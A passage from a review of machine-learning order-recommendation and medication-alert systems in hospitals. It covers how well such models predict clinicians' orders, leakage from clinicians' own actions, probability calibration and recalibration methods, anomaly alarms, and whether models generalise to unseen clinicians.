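Wang and colleagues rightly prefer average precision because a clinician doesn't care how well a model sorts the bottom of a list of 610 order sets. The frequency table also had an advantage, because they counted its frequencies over the whole dataset, including the years used for testing. The AUROC result depends on how they averaged. The table scores higher when every patient counts equally, but ClinicNet scores higher, 0.967 to 0.950, when every record entry counts equally.

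### What newer models predict well and badly

Next-token models predict every kind of event, so researchers can see which kinds are easy to predict. Lyu and colleagues gave TWICE the true history at each of 571,002 sampled positions and measured how often the token it ranked most likely was the one that came next.

| Next event | Likeliest token correct | Correct token in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside measurement or ventilator setting | 93% | 99% |
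| Laboratory test | 91% | 99% |
| Procedure order | 55% | 84% |
| Imaging order or type of note | 25% | 85% |
| Medication order | 20% | 68% |

TWICE's laboratory tokens represent test results, so its 91% for laboratory tests does not measure accuracy on test orders. Results from one blood sample often arrive in the same minute, and TWICE's data list them alphabetically. After the first few results of a familiar panel, the name of the next one is nearly fixed, which probably raises the score considerably.

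The 20% for medication orders probably refers only to the first of a drug's three tokens, which identifies a broad group such as antibiotics. If so, the exact drug is even harder to predict. A model that uses only the preceding token gets 0.1% of medication orders right. It would do much better if the count included second and third tokens, because they depend heavily on the token before them.

But checking only the next position in the record is a strict test of drug-order predictions, because a routine measurement may come before the order. Lyu and colleagues therefore also looked for orders in the simulated futures. They picked moments when a patient's potassium was dangerously high, or blood sugar or blood pressure was low, and asked whether a clinician would order a particular kind of drug within an hour or two. For comparison, they trained gradient boosting, a standard method that combines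 many small decision trees, on a summary of the previous 24 hours.

| Abnormal value | Order | AUROC, TWICE | AUROC, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Drug to raise it, within 1 hour | 0.935 | 0.900 |
| High potassium | Calcium into a vein, within 2 hours | 0.839 | 0.826 |
| High potassium | Insulin, within 2 hours | 0.811 | 0.785 |
| High potassium | Potassium binder, within 2 hours | 0.742 | 0.781 |
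| Low blood sugar | Dextrose or glucagon, within 1 hour | 0.714 | 0.758 |
| High potassium | Beta-agonist such as albuterol, within 2 hours | 0.652 | 0.717 |

The confidence intervals overlap for all six orders, so neither method is clearly better. The high-potassium results come from only 221 patients' stays, and clinicians ordered a beta-agonist in about 3% of them, so the result in the last row could easily change with more data. Some of these AUROCs are high, yet most of the drugs appear in the simulated futures only about half as often as clinicians ordered them.

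TWICE's next-token probabilities also work poorly for listing the codes likely to appear over a longer period. Its 50 most likely next event codes included 58% of the distinct codes in the next ten events, while a fixed list of the 50 most common codes, the same for every patient, included 66%. TWICE did better than the fixed list only when the list or the period was short.

In *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used data from 13,115 adult visits across the United States to predict whether a clinician would order at least one of 20 common laboratory tests. This happened in 59% of visits, so AUROC doesn't have the problem here that it has with rare orders. The model reached an AUROC of 0.78 using structured data such as age, vital signs and past illnesses. Adding free text about the patient's complaint and any injury raised it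 to 0.83, so the text contains information that the structured fields lack. However, a doctor couldn't use a positive prediction to choose which test to order.

All these measures count a drug as wrong if the clinician chose an equally good alternative. To avoid this, *CAREAgent* has a second language model compare the generated orders with the reference orders and accept synonyms, equivalent drugs and reasonable supporting treatments. The second model's instructions give cefazolin and cefuroxime as an example of a match. Even so, CAREAgent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 24% and 32% on three collections of patient cases. On one of them, MedChain, it got the name right for 51% of drug orders and the dose right for 12%.

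Lenient grading also causes errors. Cefazolin and cefuroxime belong to the same family of antibiotics, but cefazolin is less active against some bacteria that cause pneumonia, so a swap that is harmless before surgery could matter for our patient. A lenient judge can also still reject sensible orders. In one test case, the patient had a heart attack and a broken hip, and the reference list consisted of eight tests and scans. CAREAgent proposed five drugs, a bundle of blood tests and measures to prevent falls, and only the blood tests clearly matched the list. Aspirin is standard treatment after a heart attack, but it would count as an error here because the list contained no drugs.

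### How much is repetition?

Hospital care is repetitive, so a model can score well by predicting that recent events will repeat. Nurses measure vital signs on a schedule, and many patients have the same blood tests every morning. ClinicNet's inputs include how often each order occurred in the past day, so it can easily predict a daily blood count. Care is also similar from one patient to the next. Lyu and colleagues compared the events in a patient's real next 24 hours with those in one simulated day. Events that occurred in both made up 53% of the distinct events in either, and still 28% when the simulated day belonged to a different patient.

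Rough and colleagues tested whether their LSTM was mostly repeating patients' earlier medications by training a version without medication history. Top-10 recall fell only from 55% to 52%, so the model wasn't mostly copying the drug list. Past treatment may still have contributed more than this drop suggests, because other parts of the record contain traces of it. For example, a patient on insulin has frequent blood sugar checks, and a network can learn to predict insulin from those.

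TWICE, by Lyu and colleagues, provides cleaner evidence that a model can predict some new orders, at least when an abnormal value has just appeared and the usual response is well known. Its test for low blood pressure left out patients who had received a drug to raise blood pressure in the previous 24 hours, and its tests for high potassium left out patients who had received a drug to lower potassium. The AUROC of 0.935 for drugs that raise blood pressure therefore measures prediction of new treatment, as do the results for insulin, beta-agonists and potassium binders. The calcium result may include repeat orders, because calcium protects the heart without lowering potassium.

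Correctly predicting a repeated order saves the doctor a search but seldom reminds her of anything. If studies reported recall separately for repeated and new orders, readers could judge how useful the recommendations are for saving searches and for reminding doctors.

### Orders as evidence of what the doctor already suspects

The doctor orders blood cultures for the man with pneumonia at 21:06 and antibiotics at 21:50. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so a model that suggests antibiotics at 21:07 will usually be right, but its suggestion will rely on the doctor's own suspicion. Its accuracy would then partly measure how well it predicts the next step in the doctor's plan.

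Several studies have found that one can tell a good deal about how ill a patient was from a record of what clinicians did, even without the results. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia, using the anesthetists' scale of physical health, on which class 1 patients are healthy and class 4 patients have a life-threatening illness. Class 4 patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and almost seven times as many days with medication orders.

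The time of a test can be informative too. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, reports that hospitals collect most routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds. A test at another hour often means that somebody is worried about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) covered about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of the 174 laboratory tests compared, the timing of the test predicted survival better than its result did.

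In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as demographics, details of the admission and the first day's charges. The charges list what clinicians ordered and did, but not the test results. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models with access to the full record. A high score alone therefore can't show that a model has learned anything from the patient's physiology. The similar scores don't prove that the models with full records rely on clinicians' actions, though, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

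The clearest test is to score a model only on predictions made before clinicians acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They examined the alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Epic supplies with its record software. The alarm's AUROC was 0.62 when they counted predictions up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as taking blood cultures or giving antibiotics.

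In one of Lyu and colleagues' case studies, TWICE's estimate that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours rose to 0.86 about two hours before staff first recorded ventilator settings. When the researchers removed everything recorded in the preceding two hours, the estimate fell by 0.56. They note that the rise may reflect care that had already begun. The removed records may also have included real signs of decline, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

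Some models even use information recorded after the outcome they predict. Hospitals finalize diagnosis codes only after a patient leaves, but Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 37 of 92 studies based on MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital, used these codes to predict events during the same stay. Their models predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone with an AUROC of about 0.97. The most important codes included cardiac arrest and brain death.

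How much this matters depends on what the order recommender is for. A tool meant to save doctors typing is useful even if the doctor thought of the antibiotic first, but a reminder has to come earlier. To test how well a model could remind doctors, researchers could use the sepsis study's method and score each suggestion at a point before the clinician has placed any related order. For the man with pneumonia, that means 21:03, when the record contains his age, his vital signs and a complaint of fever and cough. Rough and colleagues instead measured their top-10 recall of 55% whenever clinicians ordered drugs, a median of 19 times per admission, and by most of those times the treatment plan was already in the record.

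## Can the predicted probabilities be trusted?

AUROC and top-k recall depend only on how a model ranks orders, so halving every probability would leave both unchanged. But a screen that shows only likely orders, or warns about unlikely ones, is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate, and often they aren't. ClinicNet's probabilities are too high, and TWICE's are about half what they should be for most of the drug orders that Lyu and colleagues checked.

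### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, clinicians place about 30% of the orders to which it gives a probability of 0.3, and the same holds for every other value. Suppose a model predicts whether doctors will order ceftriaxone for 100 patients with a cough, and gives only three different probabilities:

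| Predicted probability | Patients | Patients who got ceftriaxone | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

A reliability curve plots the observed share against the predicted probability. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the first point lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, so the model's higher probabilities are too high.

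The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between prediction and observation:

ECE = (50 × 0 + 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.10

Models give many different probabilities, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average predicted probability in each bin with how often the predicted event occurred.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the doctor placed the order and 0 if she didn't. A patient who got ceftriaxone after a prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum, and one who didn't adds 0.64. The score here is 0.161, and lower is better. Miscalibration accounts for 0.020 of it, and the other 0.141 would remain even if the model gave 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, because those values don't fully separate the patients who got the drug from those who didn't.

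A model can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling patients apart. Doctors ordered ceftriaxone for 23 of the 100 patients, so a model that predicted 0.23 for every patient would have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.177.

### How an average hides bad probabilities

Hospital catalogs contain hundreds or thousands of orders, and a given patient gets few of them. Suppose a model gives 990 of a catalog's 1,000 orders a probability of 0.001, which is correct. It gives the other ten a probability of 0.4, but clinicians place them only 20% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all the predictions is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which looks excellent, but the ten orders the doctor is likely to see have probabilities twice as high as they should be. The Brier score is about 0.003, the same as for a model that gives every order a probability of zero.

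Errors for different orders can also cancel when their predictions are pooled. If a model predicts a probability of 0.2 for both ceftriaxone and vancomycin, and doctors order them for 35% and 5% of patients, the average order rate is 20%. The pooled reliability curve is then perfect, even though the prediction for each drug is off by 15 percentage points. A separate curve for each order would reveal the errors, but it needs enough patients who received that order.

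The ECE measures gaps in percentage points, so errors in very low probabilities barely change it. If a model predicts a 1% chance that doctors will order a drug and they order it 0.1% of the time, the prediction is ten times too high but off by less than one point. Such errors matter little for a list of suggestions but a great deal for an alarm that flags unlikely orders.

Some papers don't report calibration. Tadigotla (2026) points out in *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* that the paper on GT-BEHRT, a transformer that predicts heart failure, reports no calibration curve, Brier score or expected calibration error.

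### Weighted losses raise every probability

Clinicians place so few of the possible orders that a network can achieve a low loss by giving nearly all of them a low probability. Developers often counter this by multiplying the penalty for a missed order by a positive weight, *w*, as Wang and colleagues did with ClinicNet. The practice continues in *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026), which predicts complications in hospital patients with diabetes and uses a separate weight for each complication.

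The weight changes what the network's output means. Take a group of patients whose true probability of getting an order is p, and let q be the network's output for them. The average weighted loss is

L(q) = −[w p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where wp ÷ q = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1, this reduces to q = p, so the ordinary loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. With w = 10, the best output for an order that 5% of such patients get is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

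| True probability | Best output with w = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |

The weight multiplies the odds of every order by ten. Using the same weight for all orders does not change their ranking, so it does not affect AUROC or top-k recall. Separate weights for each order could change the ranking. For example, an order with a true probability of 20% and a weight of 2 would get a predicted probability of 33%, below the 53% for an order with a true probability of 10% and a weight of 10.

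ClinicNet's predicted probabilities were inflated. In the comparison with order sets, Wang and colleagues counted every order that scored at least 0.50 as a prediction, and clinicians placed 32% of those orders. If the model had been calibrated, clinicians would have placed at least half. Logistic regression, trained without a weight, reached the same recall at a cutoff of 0.11. The weight probably explains most of the excess, but some may come from testing on patients from later years than the training patients.

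Changing the mix of training examples has much the same effect. *Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data*, by Balestra, Chen and colleagues, describes a model that predicts which batches of drug orders at a New York hospital system will need a pharmacist to intervene. About 5.5% of batches did, but the researchers rebalanced the training data so that half did. This is roughly equivalent to giving those batches a weight of 17, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 5.5%. Of the test batches that scored 0.5 or more, 29% had needed an intervention.

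Anyone who knows the weight w can undo its effect on the model's raw output q by computing the probability p = q ÷ (q + w(1 − q)). Showing doctors ClinicNet's raw output beside each suggestion would mislead them, even if the suggestions were in the best possible order.

### Noise from counting simulated futures

TWICE's training loss has no such weight, but its probabilities come from counting how many of 50 simulated futures contain an event. If the model's own probability for an event is p, the standard error of a count over n futures is

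√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.1 and n = 50, the standard error is about 0.04, so two runs for the same patient could easily give 0.06 and 0.14. Halving the error takes four times as many simulated futures. The error is larger when some futures run out of tokens before the outcome is determined.

This noise can worsen calibration even when the underlying probability is exactly right. If every patient has a 10% chance of getting an order, it might appear in eight of 50 simulated futures for some patients, giving an estimate of 0.16, and in only two for others, giving an estimate of 0.04. Clinicians will still place the order for 10% of each group, so the reliability curve is flat instead of sloping upward. With ten equal bins, the ECE is about 0.03. The effect is smaller for real patients because their probabilities differ much more.

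### How well calibrated is TWICE?

On test patients, TWICE had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.030 over 19 prediction tasks. The best conventional model, which Lyu and colleagues trained separately on each task, had an ECE of 0.012. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.0892 for TWICE and 0.0889 for the conventional model. TWICE had the higher area under the precision-recall curve, so its better separation of patients probably made up for its worse calibration in the Brier score.

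TWICE's ECE varied widely across tasks. It was 0.089 for predicting that staff would lower a patient's oxygen setting and 0.065 for kidney injury, where the conventional model stayed below 0.01. The only order among the 19 tasks was for imaging within six hours. TWICE did fairly well on it, with an ECE of 0.015 against the conventional model's 0.010 and a better Brier score.

The predicted probabilities were less reliable for drug orders. For each of the six orders that may follow an abnormal value, Lyu and colleagues also compared its mean probability in the simulated futures with how often clinicians placed it.

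| Abnormal value | Order | Clinicians placed it | Mean predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin, within 2 hours | 26% | 12% |
| High potassium | Calcium into a vein, within 2 hours | 24% | 12% |
| High potassium | Potassium binder, within 2 hours | 7% | 3% |
| High potassium | Beta-agonist, within 2 hours | 3% | 2% |
| Low blood sugar | Dextrose or glucagon, within 1 hour | 14% | 7% |
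| Low blood pressure | Drug to raise it, within 1 hour | 14% | 14% |

For four of the six orders, the mean predicted probability was only 40% to 50% of the actual rate. The gap for insulin is too large to be chance, since clinicians ordered it in about 57 of the 221 high-potassium cases and TWICE's probabilities add up to about 27. TWICE still ranked patients reasonably well for insulin, with an AUROC of 0.81, but a screen set to suggest insulin whenever the probability passed 25% would have missed many patients who got it.

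The shortfall disappeared when Lyu and colleagues compared one simulated day with the real next day for 5,747 patients. Only one of 255 drug groups occurred at a detectably different rate. The model's ordering rates look right when averaged over all patients and a whole day, but they were mostly too low in the first hour or two after a dangerous result, when a recommendation would matter most.

### Recalibration

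Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match what happened to a separate group of patients. The three usual methods differ in how flexibly they can change the probabilities. Two of them adjust the log-odds, z = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), where q is the model's original probability, and convert the result back into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ.

Platt scaling replaces q with σ(az + b), choosing the a and b that minimize the ordinary loss on the new patients. It can exactly correct for a weighted loss, because a weight of w adds ln w to the log-odds, and setting a = 1 and b = −ln w subtracts it.

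Temperature scaling replaces q with σ(z ÷ T), where the temperature T is the only number to fit. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward 0.5, which helps when a model's outputs are too extreme in both directions. It can't correct the distortion from a weighted loss. With w = 10, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 9%, but its log-odds are zero, so dividing them by any temperature leaves the output at 0.5.

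Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. In the ceftriaxone example it would replace 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.6. If the observed shares had been 10%, 25% and 20%, it would have merged the last two groups, because it cannot assign a lower probability to a higher score. It can correct a curve of almost any rising shape, but it needs more data than the other methods and can fit random variation in a small sample.

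Lyu and colleagues didn't recalibrate TWICE. If none of a patient's 50 simulated futures contains insulin, the estimated probability is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity, so recalibrating with Platt scaling can't change it. Isotonic regression can, by replacing the zero with the rate at which clinicians ordered insulin for all patients with a count of zero.

The main limit is that rare orders provide few examples for fitting a calibration curve. Clinicians ordered a potassium binder in only about 15 of the 221 high-potassium cases. For an order that one patient in 1,000 gets, collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 patients. Developers can fit one curve for all orders together, but errors in opposite directions still cancel out, as they did for ceftriaxone and vancomycin.

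Recalibration also barely changes how a model ranks patients for any one order, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly. The new curve reflects the clinicians, hospital and years in the data used to fit it, so it may be wrong for a particular doctor or at another hospital.

### Withholding uncertain suggestions

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, their sum estimates how many of the suggested orders the doctor will place. Suppose the ten most likely orders for a patient have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, followed by five of 0.04. These add up to 3, so the doctor will place about three of the ten. If the screen shows only the three orders above 0.5, she will place about 2.3 of them. The share of useful suggestions rises from 30% to 77%, but she now has to search for an average of 0.7 orders that the longer list would have shown.

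If the tool is meant to remind a doctor of orders she might forget, a high probability cutoff would remove many of the reminders and keep the orders she was about to place anyway. The orders with the highest probabilities are mostly ones that nearly every doctor places, such as the blood count. An order that half of doctors forget can't have a calibrated probability much above 0.5, however much the patient needs it.

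Singh and colleagues studied a related use of uncertainty, selective generation, in their system for matching an intended order to one of 20 catalog entries. A small language model first scores each entry separately, by comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no" when the prompt asks whether the entry fits. The system applies the softmax function to the 20 scores and computes the normalized entropy of the resulting weights, w:

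U = −Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ ÷ ln 20

U is 0 if one entry has all the weight and 1 if all 20 have equal weight. When U is above 0.90, about the value for an even split among 15 entries, the model makes a second, slower attempt and writes out a ranking of all 20 together.

| Method | Top entry matched the signed order | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast scores only | 45% | 0.5 seconds |
| Slow ranking when U is above 0.90 | 56% | 2.7 seconds |
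| Slow ranking every time | 61% | 5.0 seconds |

The rule sent 96 of the 214 lists to the slow ranking, which corrected the top entry in 30 of them and made a correct one wrong in six. Singh and colleagues also tried sending the 96 lists with the smallest gap between the two best scores, but agreement was 52%, the same as when they chose 96 lists at random. The spread of all 20 scores was therefore a better guide to which lists to send than the gap between the top two.

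The clinician still gets a list every time, so the study tests how to allocate computing time, not when to withhold suggestions. A hospital could use the same measure to withhold them, but in these cases 45% of requests would have received none. Singh and colleagues warn that U isn't calibrated clinical uncertainty. A value of 0.90 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error, so a hospital would first have to measure how often the top entry is wrong at each level of U.

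### Flagging improbable orders

Warnings about very unlikely orders rely on the other end of the scale. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes this method as anomaly detection.

Improbable orders are common when taken together. Suppose 1,500 of the orders in a catalog each have a probability of 0.1% for a given patient on a given day. If the model is calibrated, clinicians will place an average of 1.5 of them for such a patient that day. An alarm for every such order would go off often, even though most of the orders could be sensible.

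Suppose the man with pneumonia mentions that he skinned some wild rabbits last week. His doctor suspects tularemia, a rare infection that people catch from animals, and orders streptomycin, a standard treatment. Hardly any pneumonia patients get streptomycin, and the rabbits appear only in her notes, so the order looks like a mistake to a model that uses only structured data. But if she orders a blood count with the wrong chart open, the order is wrong even though it looks normal.

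Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, tested such an alarm at a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal. Their network learned from 2.8 million drug orders to compress a patient's list of drugs and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar combinations well, so a drug it fails to rebuild counts as atypical. Over five months, 25 pharmacists rated 12,471 orders as typical or atypical before they saw the network's predictions.

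The network flagged 470 orders, of which the pharmacists had rated 166 (35%) atypical. It missed 465 of the 631 orders they had rated atypical. It did better at flagging whole drug lists. According to the pharmacists' earlier ratings, 49% of the lists it flagged contained something atypical. After seeing the predictions, the pharmacists agreed with 66% of the flagged lists. They may have noticed something they had missed earlier, or simply gone along with the predictions.

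The pharmacists were judging whether orders fitted usual practice, so even full agreement with them would have shown only that the network could spot unusual orders. Some of the pharmacists said they might have judged whether orders were appropriate instead. Hogue and colleagues concluded that the model shouldn't be used alone, because unusual orders can be legitimate and common ones can be poor. They suggest combining it with fixed rules that don't depend on local habits.

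Experts don't agree closely on which orders are appropriate, either. At the same hospital, Thibault and Lebel, in *An application of machine learning to assist medication order review by pharmacists*, trained a network to predict the next drug order from the previous 30. The drug clinicians ordered was among the network's 30 most likely predictions for 80% of the test orders, so an alarm for any drug outside the top 30 would have gone off for one order in five. When pharmacists rated a sample of 20 orders, their agreement had a kappa of 0.283, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

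MedAware, a commercial system, has had better results. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a chart review found 96 of 126 alerts valid, and three-quarters of the valid ones had medium or high clinical value. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports that in clinical use the system raised 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions, which led to 135 prescriptions being changed or cancelled. Neither result shows how many errors the system missed, but it is worth having because it interrupted for only 0.4% of prescriptions and nearly half of those were changed or cancelled.

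One reason may be that MedAware detects doses that are too high or too low. A dose ten times larger than any other patient's is nearly always a mistake, whereas an unusual drug may be a good treatment for an unusual illness. ClinicNet, TWICE and the Montreal network all leave out the dose, so they can't catch dosing errors, for which rarity is the best evidence. Models that count simulated futures also can't reliably distinguish rare orders from those no doctor would ever place, because an order with a true probability of 1% has a 61% chance of appearing in none of 50 futures.

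An alert can also be correct without being useful. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports that at one outside hospital, 309 of 310 alerts were technically correct, but reviewers considered only 82 clinically useful.

Balestra and colleagues avoided rarity altogether and trained their model on pharmacists' interventions. Its 17 inputs describe the clinician's recent activity and the orders themselves, such as how many patients the clinician had dealt with in the past hour, and include nothing from the patient's medical history. The choice of cutoff makes it into very different tools:

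| Cutoff | Batches flagged, of 5,488 | Flags that needed an intervention | Interventions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 3,553 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 848 | 29% | 77% |
| 0.83 | 250 | 52% | 41% |

The researchers doubted that the model was precise enough to interrupt doctors. They proposed the lowest cutoff, which would let pharmacists give low priority to the 1,935 batches below it, only two of which had needed an intervention. This seems a better use of the model than an alarm, because pharmacists already check nearly everything. Pharmacist interventions are also a closer measure of whether an order was wrong than rarity is, though they leave out mistakes that pharmacists didn't notice or record.

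### What a calibrated 0.8 means

Suppose developers recalibrate a model until its reliability curve is perfect, and it gives vancomycin a probability of 0.8 for patients like the man with pneumonia. That means doctors ordered vancomycin for 80% of the patients with that score. We can't tell from the score how many of them had an infection that needed it, which could be 80 in 100 or 10 in 100.

If ten of every hundred patients needed vancomycin, and the hospital persuaded its doctors to stop giving it to the rest, a predicted probability of 0.8 would become badly calibrated. After the developers recalibrated the model on the new records, it would predict 0.1, although the patients would be just as ill and need the same drugs.

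## Whose habits does the model copy, and does it work for clinicians it has not seen?

A probability of 0.8 that a man with pneumonia will have vancomycin ordered describes what clinicians do on average, but his doctor may order the drug far more or less often than her colleagues. Most order recommenders are provider-agnostic, meaning developers train them on many clinicians' orders together and hospitals use them without entering who is ordering. How well such a model works for her depends on how closely her ordering habits match those of the doctors in the training data.

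### A weighted average of habits

Let pⱼ(x) be the probability that clinician j places an order for a patient with record x, and let wⱼ(x) be the share of such patients whom clinician j treats. A perfectly trained provider-agnostic model predicts

p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) pⱼ(x)

Suppose two groups of doctors at a hospital see the same kinds of patients in equal numbers. For patients with a certain record, group A orders a drug 90% of the time and group B orders it 10% of the time, so half of these patients get the drug. A model that predicts 50% for each of them is perfectly calibrated overall, but its prediction is 40 points too low for group A's patients and 40 points too high for group B's.

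The Brier score is worse for this model (0.25) than it would be for one that used the doctor's group as an input (0.09). If the screen shows every order with a predicted probability above 40%, all the doctors will see the drug, and group B will turn it down nine times out of ten. The 50% prediction also doesn't help anyone decide which group treats its patients better.

Doctors can disagree a great deal about the same patients. In *Machine learning models to predict the warfarin discharge dosage*, five physicians each chose a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for the same 40 cases. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.36, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Each physician tended to stay within a personal range of doses, so a model trained on all their prescriptions would spread its probability over all five ranges.

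In hospital care as a whole, though, the patient usually matters much more than the doctor. *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation* covers 44,371 patients of 204 internal medicine physicians at six hospitals. Differences between physicians accounted for 7.4% of the variation in length of stay, and 5.1% after adjustment for the patients' characteristics. Even a small share can mean a large difference in practice. Average stays for physicians at the 10th and 90th percentiles within the same hospital differed by 50 to 108 hours, depending on the hospital.

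The length-of-stay figure gives a rough sense of scale, though length of stay isn't an order. A yes-or-no order that half of patients get has a variance of 0.25. If clinicians accounted for 5% of that, the standard deviation between them would be about 0.11 (the square root of 0.0125). With two equal groups of doctors, one would then order the drug for about 39% of patients and the other for about 61%, so the model's prediction of 50% would be off by 11 points instead of 40.

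The weights in the formula depend on the record, so a model can partly work out who is ordering. ClinicNet's input includes the patient's treatment team, which lets it learn a team's habits directly. A sequence model can pick up the same information from earlier orders. Suppose group A orders blood cultures for 80% of these patients and group B for 20%, and that within each group the two orders are unrelated. Once a blood culture appears in the record, the chance that the doctor belongs to group A rises from 50% to 80%, and the prediction for the drug becomes

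0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The patient's condition hasn't changed, and the model has only learned something about the doctor.

This may be part of why predictions improve as a record gets longer. Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, trained a transformer on 180,000 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Its only input was the sequence of actions that clinicians had already taken, without any test results. When the history was shorter than 50 tokens, at least one of the model's ten most likely actions was among those that came next in 21% of cases. When the history had 400 tokens or more, the figure was 55%. Knecht and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra information in a longer history. Some of that information is probably about the patient and some about the clinicians, and the experiment can't separate the two.

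### The same doctors on both sides of the split

A model that has learned individual doctors' habits will do well in testing if the same doctors placed the orders in the test set. Most studies allow this because they split the data by patient. With an 80/20 split, a doctor who treated 500 patients will have about 400 in the training set and 100 in the test set.

A newer study, *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It used 707,598 visits by patients aged 65 or over to Penn Medicine, an academic health system in Pennsylvania. The study's network predicts diagnoses and 1,000 kinds of laboratory, imaging and consultation orders, and the researchers tested it on the last year of visits.

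| Study | What separated the test cases from the training cases |
|---|---|
| Rough and colleagues | Different patients |
| Lyu and colleagues | Different patients |
| Wang and colleagues | Different patients, later years |
| Streiffer and colleagues | A later year |
| Knecht and colleagues | Different visits |
| Singh and colleagues | Different ordering cases |

None of these studies held out clinicians. Three of the splits don't fully separate patients either. Streiffer and colleagues divided the visits by date, so patients who came both before and during the test year are in both the training and test data. Knecht and colleagues' 180,000 visits came from 115,000 patients, so one visit by a patient could be in the training data and another in the test data. Singh and colleagues state that the same patient could appear in both parts of their split.

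A stricter test uses clinicians who were left out of training. Researchers choose, say, a fifth of the doctors, remove every hospital stay in which any of them placed an order, and train the model on the rest. They then compare its accuracy on the held-out doctors' orders with its accuracy on new patients of the doctors it trained on, using similar patients from the same months. If the model does worse for the held-out doctors, it was relying on habits it had seen in training.

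They also need separate results for each held-out doctor. In the example with groups A and B, a random sample of new doctors would contain about equal numbers from each group, so the pooled predictions would look calibrated again. Only the separate curves would show the 40-point errors.

Such a test is hard to set up in hospitals because several people place orders for one patient. On many American teaching services, a supervising physician, a senior resident and two interns share the patient, and the interns place most of the orders. Specialists also place orders. The accreditor of American residency programs requires internal medicine residents to place all orders for their patients, but *Residents or Consultants* (Parajuli, Ali and colleagues, 2020) describes a general perception that consultants and others write many of them.

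Suppose five clinicians, drawn at random from the staff, place orders during each stay. If researchers hold out a fifth of the staff, only 0.8⁵ = 33% of stays involve no held-out clinicians, so they lose two-thirds of the training data. Only 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of stays involve held-out clinicians alone. Holding out whole teams loses less data because team members share patients. But residents rotate between teams, and orders that follow a supervisor's preferences are logged under other people's names. The man with pneumonia got blood cultures because his doctor's supervisor always asks for them. If the researchers held out the doctor but not the supervisor, the model would already have seen that habit in training.

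Rough and colleagues couldn't have run this test, because the university removed physicians' names before it shared the records. Streiffer and colleagues could match visits to clinicians, so their data might allow it. They reported an AUROC of 0.812 over all orders, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.811 to 0.814, which they obtained by resampling the test data. With 104,799 test visits the interval is bound to be narrow, and it describes only how much the score would vary with other visits to much the same clinicians. Resampling clinicians would give an interval for new clinicians, which would almost certainly be wider.

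### Learning from everyone or from the best

Developers might prefer to choose which clinicians' habits a model copies. Stanford's Scope blog, in *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?*, describes a study by the OrderRex group that compared choosing the clinicians with learning from all of them. The researchers used inpatient records from 2010 to 2013 and scored 1,822 clinicians by how much their patients' 30-day death rate differed from the expected rate. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality.

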